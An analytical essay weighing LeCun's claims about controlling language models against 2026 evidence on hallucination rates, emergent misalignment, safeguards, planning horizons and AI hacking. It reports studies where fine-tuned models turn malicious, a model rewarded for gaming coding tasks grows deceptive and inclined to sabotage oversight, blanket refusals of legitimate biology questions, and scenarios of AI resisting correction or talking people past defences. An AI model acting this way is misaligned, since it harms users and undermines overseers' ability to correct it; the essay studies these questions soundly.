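Fine-tuning, the second stage, could teach a model to say "I don't know". But most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that guesses a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on average it scores higher than one that admits it doesn't know. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests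 are rewarding bluffing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that the tests encourage guessing but don't directly cause hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A right answer earns 1 point. At t = 90% the penalty is 9 points, so a guess that is 90% likely to be right earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 on average, the same as not answering. A less likely guess loses points on average. *Nature* published a version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in May 2026.

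Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which leaves open the possibility that fine-tuning could eliminate them. Their example is a system that answers from a database of questions and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a 2024 result by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The two claims are compatible because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the true answer as a hallucination, which usually includes "I don't know". A model can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer, but it can't answer every question correctly. Neither result establishes how often a useful model must be wrong.

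### Hallucination rates in 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests models on difficult factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, so a model that always guesses scores 100% however many it answers correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a rate of 88% for both that model and its predecessor on an earlier version of the test. On the current version, Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%. The questions have changed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that change alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

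Other developers have made a different trade-off between right and wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, 68%, but its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) is 46, so it must get about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which works out at about 59% right and under 5% wrong. Carbon gets fewer questions right than Fable but gives less than a quarter as many wrong answers. Developers evidently have a good deal of control over when a model guesses, which fits Kalai's theory better than the claim that models "cannot be made factual".

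Models do worse on obscure material and in longer conversations. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research papers and programming, each with follow-up questions from another model. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge looked the source up. A claim failed if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, with about 30% of its claims failing. Without search, about 60% failed. For GPT-5.2 Thinking with search, the figure was 38.2%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

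These rates partly reflect strict marking, since a true statement with the wrong source also fails. Two human annotators agreed with the judge on about 88% of its verdicts about whether a source supported a claim. Still, models do much better on easier tests. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with search had already reached 95.1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, roughly 3% of which are faulty. Models are close to perfect on well-documented facts but unreliable on niche ones, much as LeCun would expect.

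Models also still struggle to recognise when a question cannot be answered. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested them in artificial environments where the researchers knew every fact. When the right response was "cannot determine", even the best models, GPT-5.5 and o3, were wrong about a quarter of the time.

Progress has been uneven too. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often models recommended software packages that don't exist. Five models, tested on about 40,000 requests each, invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. The best model of 2024 had invented 3.6%. Several of the five were small or cheap models, so these results don't show the best that developers could do in 2026. By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that require a web search.

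LeCun is therefore right that no amount of fine-tuning has produced a model that is always factual, and about where errors are most common. He is wrong if he means that fine-tuning barely helps.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can cause worse misbehaviour than false statements, as Jan Betley and colleagues showed in the 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

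*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear in controls where the researchers trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had wanted for teaching. So flawed code in the training data wasn't enough to cause the effect. It seems to have mattered that the answers were harmful to someone who had asked for honest help.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, again with 6,000 examples in each. They asked 44 test questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent toward people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice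 caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the developers gave the model no bad answers to copy and only rewarded it for producing its own.

Other groups have found the same effect in other models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) tested OLMo 3 7B, a small open model that gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before the training. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time.

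These models had not been trained on questions about ruling the world or making quick money, but their answers to them changed, which is evidence against the lookup table comparison. A model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one subject can alter its behaviour on every other. This is also why ordinary safety training works on requests its developers didn't anticipate. LeCun's argument needs amending, because the main problem with untrained prompts is that developers can't be sure how training will affect the model's answers, not that it will have no effect.

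The experiments used deliberately bad data, usually with nothing else mixed in, so they don't show how likely this is to happen by accident. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on harmful advice mixed with ordinary chat, and only one became clearly misaligned, at 18%. Wang and colleagues found that natural, human-written data had the effect only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. But they also rewarded a model for gaming real programming tasks, which can happen in ordinary training. That model became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious.

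### The case that trained models are easy to control

AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued the opposite of LeCun's first claim in a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*. They point out that a neural network is a "white box" to its developers, who can read and change every number in it. Developers can also copy the network, test it in thousands of invented situations, and adjust all its parameters toward the behavior they prefer. Nobody can do this to a human brain, yet parents and schools mostly raise decent people with much cruder methods. Belrose and Pope also expect models to pick up human values early in training, because human writing is full of them.

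LeCun made a similar argument about machines in general in 2019, saying that engineers can alter a machine's objectives directly. Belrose and Pope in effect extend that argument to language models, which he calls uncontrollable. Everyday experience supports them, since people now rely on language models to follow long, detailed instructions, and the models mostly do.

The research on emergent misalignment supports them in some ways. Wang and colleagues trained a second network to break GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million components, called features, and looked for the ones that had become more active after the bad training. Ten of these strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The researchers called the most effective one a "toxic persona" because it is active on text by morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original model malicious, and turning it down made the misaligned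 models behave better. In some cases it showed that a training run was going wrong before the test questions did.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) also adjusted single features in four open models. They induced misaligned answers at rates of up to 62% and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. Wang and colleagues used an even simpler method to reverse misalignment. They fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code on about 200 harmless examples, and its measured misalignment disappeared.

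Still, researchers can read every number in a model without understanding what the numbers do. They discovered emergent misalignment by asking a model questions, and only afterwards located the features responsible. They also tested the fix on only a few dozen questions. The models in these experiments didn't resist correction, so the results don't show that retraining would work as well on a model that tried to avoid it.

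Safeguards have become much stronger. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get past one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse as for a model released six months earlier. But determined experts could still get past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

Developers can make a system safer by having it refuse more requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had the system hand some requests to an older, weaker model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in one general set of tests, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that the system refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. Safeguards can evidently block almost a whole subject if a company is willing to turn away legitimate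 users. But handing a request to another model is a control placed around the language model, separate from fine-tuning the model itself.

### One failure in a million

If a company reduces its model's rate of serious failures to one in a million requests, someone who makes 20 requests a day would expect to see a failure about once in 137 years, and could reasonably call the model safe. But if the model handles a billion requests a day, it fails about a thousand times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the model gets birthdays wrong or deletes hospital records.

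Even establishing such a rate is hard. To be 95% confident that it is below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure, and no number of trials can show that it is zero. The trials must also resemble real use. If all the failures come from one unusual kind of prompt, the average failure rate may be one in a million even though anyone who finds that kind of prompt gets a failure every time.

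Existing models are far from this standard on some simple questions. In December 2026, Google DeepMind published a test of how often models get easy questions right *every* time. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model scored 92.4%. Someone who asks such a question once will probably get the right answer, but a company that builds a product on the model has to plan for wrong answers.

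LeCun's first claim therefore holds if "controllable" means guaranteed never to give a bad answer. Fine-tuning makes bad answers rarer without ruling them out, and nobody can check every prompt. But any system that learns its behaviour from examples would probably fail this standard too, and LeCun doesn't always apply it to his own proposal. In the 2024 interview, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he said that language models "are not controllable", and a minute later that his guardrails would come without a mathematical proof of safety and would need correcting as they went wrong.

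If it means *reliable enough*, the claim is false for many uses and true for others. A programmer who runs the code before using it can live with an invented package name in one mention out of 25. A patient who acts on unchecked medical advice can't live with anything like that rate. The evidence also shows rates changing a great deal with training, sometimes within a year, so a verdict on the models of 2024 doesn't settle the matter for those of 2026. (LeCun himself said in October 2026 that developers can fine-tune language models against dangerous answers, which is hard to square with the broadest reading of his slide.)

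The argument from untrained prompts has little bearing on whether a language model is *containable and correctable*. Developers can retrain a model that misbehaves, adjust its internals, put filters around it or withdraw it, and they have done all of these. But they can do so only after they notice the problem, and by then a model with open access to other people's computers may already have done damage.

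## How the two claims can both be true

LeCun's two claims are consistent because they are about different machines. He thinks that nobody can control language models, but that they are too weak for this to matter much. According to a forum post about his MIT lecture, he agrees with many AI safety researchers that autoregressive models are uncontrollable, and "just thinks they aren't powerful enough to be a threat". He thinks machines strong enough to threaten humanity will work differently, and that people will be able to control them.

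Spelled out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can guarantee that a language model will behave safely.
2. Language models are too weak to do catastrophic harm.
3. AI systems strong enough to do such harm will have a different design.
4. People will be able to control systems of that design.
5. Progress will be gradual, so people will find and fix faults in time.

### What LeCun has said for each premise

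The claim that language models come without guarantees is the verdict on his Harvard slides, if "controllable" has its strictest sense there.

In a public debate with Adam Brown, a physicist and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, LeCun argued that language models are too weak to be a serious threat. Brown warned of AI systems that develop goals of their own and deceive people. According to The Decoder, LeCun answered that AI becomes dangerous only when it can act autonomously, and that language models pose no existential threat at present because they cannot truly plan. This makes his claim testable, because his argument would no longer hold if language models learned to plan.

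His case for a different design is mostly about the physical world. At a panel in Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun said the next breakthrough would not come from ever-larger language models (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*). He said AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. But this alone doesn't establish the third premise, because a system that can't load a dishwasher may still be able to break into a hospital's computers.

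LeCun's proposed design is objective-driven AI, and its central part is a world model. He defines a world model as a system that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state (Brown University, 2026). At the Seoul event, he asked how anyone could make sure that a system "will act in ways that are proper or safe" if it cannot predict the consequences of its own actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

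That question connects the first four premises. In LeCun's view, language models are both weak and unsafe because they cannot reliably predict what their actions will lead to. A world model would supply this ability, making machines both stronger and easier to control. This gives him a substantive reason for holding both claims. However, the argument shows at most that prediction is necessary for safety. A burglar also predicts the consequences of his actions, and a machine that predicts well could find plans that a badly written guardrail fails to rule out.

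LeCun bases his claim about gradual progress on the history of other technologies. In the MIT lecture, he compared worrying about superhuman AI today to worrying about the safety of turbojet engines in 1920, 19 years before the first jet aircraft flew. He wrote on Twitter that every new technology follows the same course: people build a prototype, try it on a small scale, deploy it in a limited way, fix the problems and only then release it widely, at which point governments set safety standards.

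### What fails if a premise is false

The five premises are compatible because they could all hold in one consistent scenario. For the next twenty years, companies could go on selling language models that sometimes invent facts or delete the wrong files but never become able to do much worse. Meanwhile, laboratories could build objective-driven machines with world models, first about as capable as a rat, then a cat, then a person, with engineers correcting the faults of each generation before building the next. Language models could be uncontrollable and these machines controllable without contradiction, since they are different kinds of machine.

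LeCun's claims can be consistent and still be false. His optimism depends much more on some premises than on others, and it doesn't depend at all on his claim that nobody can guarantee a language model's behaviour. If fine-tuning could provide that guarantee, he would be wrong about language models, but the world would be safer than he thinks, and he would lose only one of his reasons for building something else.

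LeCun's pessimism about controlling language models makes it more important that they are weak. If they are already strong enough to do catastrophic harm, companies are running systems that are both dangerous and uncontrollable, and a better design in ten years won't protect anyone from them. According to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), Bengio told a United Nations meeting in September 2026 that to pose a serious risk, a system must have a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it to act. LeCun doesn't trust fine-tuning to rule out bad behaviour, so for language models he relies on their lack of capability. If they became capable enough, he would have to rely on restricting their environment. But Bengio expects that if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, some AI systems will almost certainly be smart enough to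 get through people's defences, perhaps by persuading somebody to help.

Someone may also agree that language models are weak today but deny that stronger systems will have a different design. On that view, the same uncontrollable kind of model would keep improving until it was dangerous, and LeCun's new design would arrive too late or not at all.

If objective-driven AI works but its guardrails don't, the outcome is worse for LeCun, because his own research programme would have produced dangerous machines, with world models that made them good at planning but didn't make them safe.

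Controlling the new machines depends on gradual progress, even if they are designed to be safe by construction. LeCun expects their guardrails to need correcting, and people will need time to do that. Gradual progress would also give people some warning if language models stopped being weak.

Suppose someone gives each of the last four premises a 90% chance of being true and treats them as independent. The chance that all four are true is then 0.9^4, or about 66%. LeCun uses the same multiplication against long answers from language models, and it has similar limits here. The premises aren't independent, and if one is false, the world may still be safe for some other reason. The remaining 34% is the chance that this argument fails, not the chance of a catastrophe.

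### What repair requires

LeCun wrote in 2019 that early jetliners had lost wings, appealing to the kind of history that the de Havilland Comet illustrates. The Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing all 56 people on board, and the British authorities grounded the fleet. Engineers put a fuselage in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until it split. They concluded that repeated pressurisation had weakened the metal, and manufacturers designed later airliners to account for this.

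The repair worked because people noticed the fault, survived it and could correct it. The crashes were hard to overlook, and though they were terrible for those on board, everyone else was still there to investigate. The Comets also could not resist being grounded.

An AI system might fail any of these conditions. It might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, so that nobody notices the fault until millions of people are using it. Its first serious failure might do too much damage for anyone to learn from it. Or nobody might be able to withdraw the system because copies are running in too many places, or be willing to because a company depends on it too heavily.

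Gradual progress doesn't ensure that repairs keep up. Suppose engineers need a year to find and fix a new kind of fault. If capability doubles every two years, the systems in use when the fix is ready are about 1.4 times as capable as the ones in which the fault appeared. If it doubles every four months, they are eight times as capable. Progress is gradual in both cases, but the fix is much less likely to work on the newer systems in the second.

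In the 2019 debate, Russell objected that people can predict some faults from theory and shouldn't wait to discover them. He was criticising what he called the standard model of AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as effectively as it can. If the objective omits something people care about, a more capable machine may do more damage to that thing. Russell thought anyone could see this without knowing how the future machine would work. He wanted researchers to abandon the standard model in advance and build machines that are uncertain about what people want and avoid interfering with things whose value is unclear.

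LeCun replied that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Developers trained each system in advance, he wrote, and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective, so it could not invent new strategies to achieve that objective. In his view, until somebody had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for an autonomous machine, their debate was as pointless as arguing about the sex of angels.

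LeCun accepted much of Russell's case. He thought they might agree, for example, that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to change a machine's objectives and do so whenever bad effects appear. But he doubted that anyone would accidentally build a machine with a bad objective that nobody could change and enough power to threaten humanity. If someone did, he thought people could attack it physically or build a second machine solely to neutralise it. He said the specialised machine would win every time if it had similar computing resources.

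Russell answered with the example of climate change. Nobody designed fossil-fuel companies as a threat to humanity, but he said they had begun planning for global warming five decades earlier and had outwitted everyone else. In his example, people noticed the problem and have so far survived it, but they have had trouble correcting it because the companies were powerful enough to resist.

Bengio argued more generally that smarter agents can exploit gaps in the rules more easily and do more damage, so people have less time and warning to react. LeCun suggested using equally powerful AI to set the objectives, similar to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. In such a network, one neural network produces images, for example, and the other, the discriminator, judges whether they are real. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge never changes, the first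 network keeps producing the same sort of output because the judge accepts it.

LeCun's preference for experiment over theory has a good record. When Ali Rahimi, another AI researcher, criticised the lack of theory in machine learning, LeCun replied that the same attitude had once led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked. He was right about neural networks. But that record comes from making AI capable, where a failed experiment usually wastes only some computing time and a few afternoons of work. It doesn't show that people can learn about the safety of very powerful systems in the same way without unacceptable harm.

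Bengio suspected that part of the dispute was about how much risk to accept. He wrote that LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance that people could fix the problem, while Russell would not. With eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of human extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, so two people could agree on the odds and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

Repair also depends on the competence of the people doing it. When LeCun compares dangerous AI to a car without brakes, he assumes that engineers will remember to include the brakes. But in October 2026 he told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. The laboratories may learn, as aircraft makers did, but until then he can't assume they are competent.

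### Did LeCun change his mind in Seoul?

The Seoul panel took place while the American AI industry was arguing about whether to slow development. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun opposed a slowdown and dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction. LeCun said present AI is not smart enough to control humanity and, outside mathematics and software development, only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with appropriate safety standards, AI development is safer than building jets. He added that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a system with superhuman powers could not suddenly appear and rule over people.

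According to a Chinese account of the same event, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), LeCun conceded that users can get past a language model's safety limits with certain prompts, and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain its behaviour completely. These concessions fit his slides, which had said for years that language models cannot be made "non-toxic", although his remark about fine-tuning sounds like a retraction. He hoped that objective-driven systems would do better because they would check safety constraints before acting. He admitted that this would not be simple, but called it a problem that engineering can solve.

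Both articles paraphrase him in translation, so a single verb is weak evidence of what he meant. The remarks are consistent if he meant that fine-tuning makes dangerous answers rarer but doesn't eliminate them. He would then still be claiming that nobody can *guarantee* a language model's behaviour, while allowing that the model may be reliable enough for some purposes, which is a weaker sense of control. This seems much more likely than that he abandoned his best-known criticism of language models and restated it at the same event.

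The concession weakens the contrast between language models and the design LeCun wants to replace them with, since neither comes with a guarantee. He can still argue that checking each action before taking it will work better than relying on training, and he may well be right. But nobody has measured how much better it would work, and developers can also put such checks around a language model.

His remark that present AI isn't smart enough to control humanity is also too narrow to support the premise that language models are too weak to do catastrophic harm. An AI system could help somebody make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid without being nearly smart enough to control humanity. And software, which an agent must be good at to attack computers, is one of the two fields in which he said AI does more than reproduce existing knowledge.

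LeCun used jets at MIT to illustrate how long it takes to make a technology safe, and later, in Seoul, to argue that AI could be safer than jets if appropriate standards were in place. Aviation authorities certify an airliner before it carries passengers, and investigators study every major crash. If LeCun had standards like those in mind, his comparison gives little reason to think AI is safe when companies release it without them.

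### Why optimists disagree with one another

Some people share LeCun's view that AI is unlikely to destroy humanity, but for nearly opposite reasons. They disagree with him about whether people can control the present kind of AI, and about whether it could cause a catastrophe if people failed to control it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superhuman AI since the 2000s, thinks nobody knows how to give a very capable system the goals they intend, and that such a system would probably kill everyone. Bengio has come fairly close to this position. In The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he called autonomous agents the central threat. He founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build safe and trustworthy advanced AI. He and LeCun therefore both want a new kind of system, but they disagree about how dangerous the existing kind is.

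Belrose and Pope think developers can control even very capable neural networks, so their argument doesn't depend on AI staying weak. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", put less faith in training. They argue that safety depends largely on how and where people use a model, and that familiar measures such as monitoring, audits and limited permissions can keep it under control. They also distinguish intelligence from power, because a system can only affect what it has access to, however clever it is, and organisations usually take a long time to hand over important work.

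| | Could cause a catastrophe if control failed | Could not |
|---|---|---|
| **People can control it** | Belrose and Pope; LeCun on future objective-driven AI | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| **People cannot control it** | Yudkowsky; Bengio | LeCun on language models |

The table simplifies everyone's views. Narayanan and Kapoor fit it least well because they think AI can do serious harm but expect its surroundings, more than its own weaknesses, to limit that harm. LeCun appears twice because he gives different answers for the two kinds of machine.

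These optimists give conflicting reasons, so they don't count as several supporters of the same argument. LeCun says that training cannot make language models controllable, while Belrose and Pope say that training is what makes neural networks easy to control. If LeCun is right about training, and Belrose and Pope are right not to rely on AI staying weak, the result is Yudkowsky's position, in the bottom left of the table. If Belrose and Pope are right about training and LeCun is right that language models will stay weak, there is very little to worry about. Anyone who agrees with LeCun that language models cannot be controlled therefore needs good evidence that they cannot do catastrophic harm.

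## Whether language models are still too weak to be dangerous

When LeCun argues that language models are weak, most of his examples come from children, animals and housework. In the Harvard lecture, he pointed out that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, any 10-year-old can learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in minutes, and any house cat can plan complex actions, but no machine could do the same. He linked this to Moravec's paradox, the idea that things people find easy tend to be hard for AI, and vice versa.

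LeCun thinks the cause is the data the systems learn from. A language model of 2024 had trained on about 20 trillion bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. But a four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second. The child has therefore taken in about 1.1 × 10^15 bytes, more than 50 times as much as the model. In a debate with Adam Brown in late 2025, according to The Decoder, he said the child's data only about equaled what the largest models had trained on. He then based his argument on what the child learns from that data, since babies learn about gravity and the permanence of objects within months.

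LeCun is largely right about this. Driverless taxis operate in some cities, but they needed far more than 20 hours of practice, and nobody sells a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and tidy it. But "weak" can mean lacking an animal's grasp of the physical world or lacking the means to cause large harm. The dishwasher example is evidence of weakness only in the first sense, while the too-weak reply, that language models may be uncontrollable but are harmless because they can't do much, requires weakness in the second.

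### Why a clumsy system can do damage

In May 2017, a program called WannaCry copied itself from computer to computer and locked the files on more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. NHS England estimated that hospitals had to cancel more than 19,000 appointments. WannaCry had no common sense, could not plan, and knew less about the physical world than a newborn mouse. Its authors needed a flaw in Windows and a way of exploiting it, both of which are just information. (A house cat, on the other hand, passes LeCun's test easily, and nobody worries about leaving one alone with a laptop.)

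A language model could also cause harm through people. If it explained how to make a dangerous virus to a competent person who didn't already know how, that person could do the lab work. Being unable to act physically limits what a model can do alone much more than what it can do with a human who is willing to help or doesn't know what the work is for.

Someone can share nearly all of LeCun's doubts about language models without concluding that they are too weak to be dangerous. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that they lack real understanding. When Anthropic announced a model with unusual hacking skills in April 2026, Marcus wrote in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that he suspected some exaggeration, but added that "AI doesn't need to be AGI to cause harm!"

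LeCun's argument that language models can't predict the consequences of their actions, and so can't really plan, is better than the one about the dishwasher. A system that can't plan can't pursue a harmful goal for long. If he is right, this would protect people from the scheming machines of science fiction, but accidents could still easily happen. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes LeCun himself as saying that almost no current agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that acting without this ability "might be dangerous".

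So the question is whether language models can plan well enough to cause serious harm where they do have access. Their record on long intellectual tasks is better evidence of that than a robot's performance in a kitchen.

### LeCun's list of 2024 and the record of 2026

In 2024, LeCun listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things language models do badly. One reason he gave was that a language model performs a fixed number of computational steps between input and output, however hard the question. The number of steps per token is still fixed, but models that write out their reasoning before answering can generate thousands of extra tokens on a hard problem, so the total computation is not.

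The list is out of date on mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. A computer can check the answer to each problem. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The test measures whether a model can find the right answer to a problem that some human already knows how to solve, not whether it can choose a good problem or prove something new.

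Models have since done that too. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The conjecture compares two ways of computing a single number from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 grid, both formulas have about 2.4 × 10^18 terms, but the minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts, so a computer can work it out in a few thousand steps. VP ≠ VNP implies that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

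Both companies published versions of the proof for the Lean proof checker. Nobody had written this proof down before, so the models can't have been reciting it. LeCun had exempted mathematics and software from his remark about recycled knowledge six weeks earlier, in Seoul. Still, failed attempts at a proof do no harm, unlike an agent's mistakes on the open internet.

### Tasks that take people a week

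Planning is harder to test than mathematics. The closest thing to a standard measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an agent is likely to complete half the time. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and gave each agent six attempts at each task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

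METR's typical long task is like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because someone could split them up. An agent probably couldn't do well at these long tasks without some form of planning, whether or not it has the kind of world model LeCun wants.

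In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning it could finish tasks that take a person about that long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks, because the older set could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

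The "week" is a rough figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 40 hours could be anything from about two working days to more than two weeks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Difficulty climbs steadily only above that, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early progress look less impressive than the chart suggests, and the recent progress more impressive.

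OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how many of the tasks that the company's researchers hand to agents get done without further help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. Success varied widely by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*) but failed at 75% of the harder programming tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

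These two measurements seem to contradict each other. Agents succeed about half the time at week-long tasks in METR's tests, but about half the time at three-hour tasks in OpenAI's offices. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made the same point using a stricter standard of 80% success. He compared the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for OpenAI's and Google's models with what the companies had observed internally. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

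Much of the gap probably comes from the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and mostly have answers a computer can mark. Real work depends on past conversations, half-remembered decisions and a sense of what the boss wants. The people METR times are also new to the material, so a "two-hour task" is what a new hire could do in two hours, and an experienced employee might need far less.

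Naam's criticism is a good one if the question is when AI will replace researchers. Whether it also applies to danger depends on the kind of work a harmful task resembles. Breaking into a computer is rather like METR's tasks, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't, and finds out at once. Deceiving a government for a year, or quietly building a business empire, is much more like the messy work that agents do badly. So LeCun can fairly cite this evidence against stories about long conspiracies, but it doesn't help him much with hacking.

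Agents have other weaknesses that fit LeCun's general view. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, some of Epoch's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. In these cases the models mostly lacked judgment, which is a different gap from the one LeCun points to in kitchens, but he can fairly say that something is still missing.

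LeCun has somewhat revised his assessment. At the VivaTech trade fair in June 2026, he called language models useful and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but said they offer no path to human-level intelligence (French Tech Journal, *LLM-pilled*). He could be right about that, but a system that is superhuman at some coding and well below human level at everything else may already be dangerous, because hospitals, banks and power stations rely on computers.

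### Claude Mythos and hacking

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not release the model to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Mythos had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, sometimes chaining several together.

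Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound powerful, and many people suspected hype. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It distinguished between finding a flaw in software and exploiting it, both of which an attacker must do. Exploiting a flaw means working out how to use it to make a computer do something its owner didn't allow.

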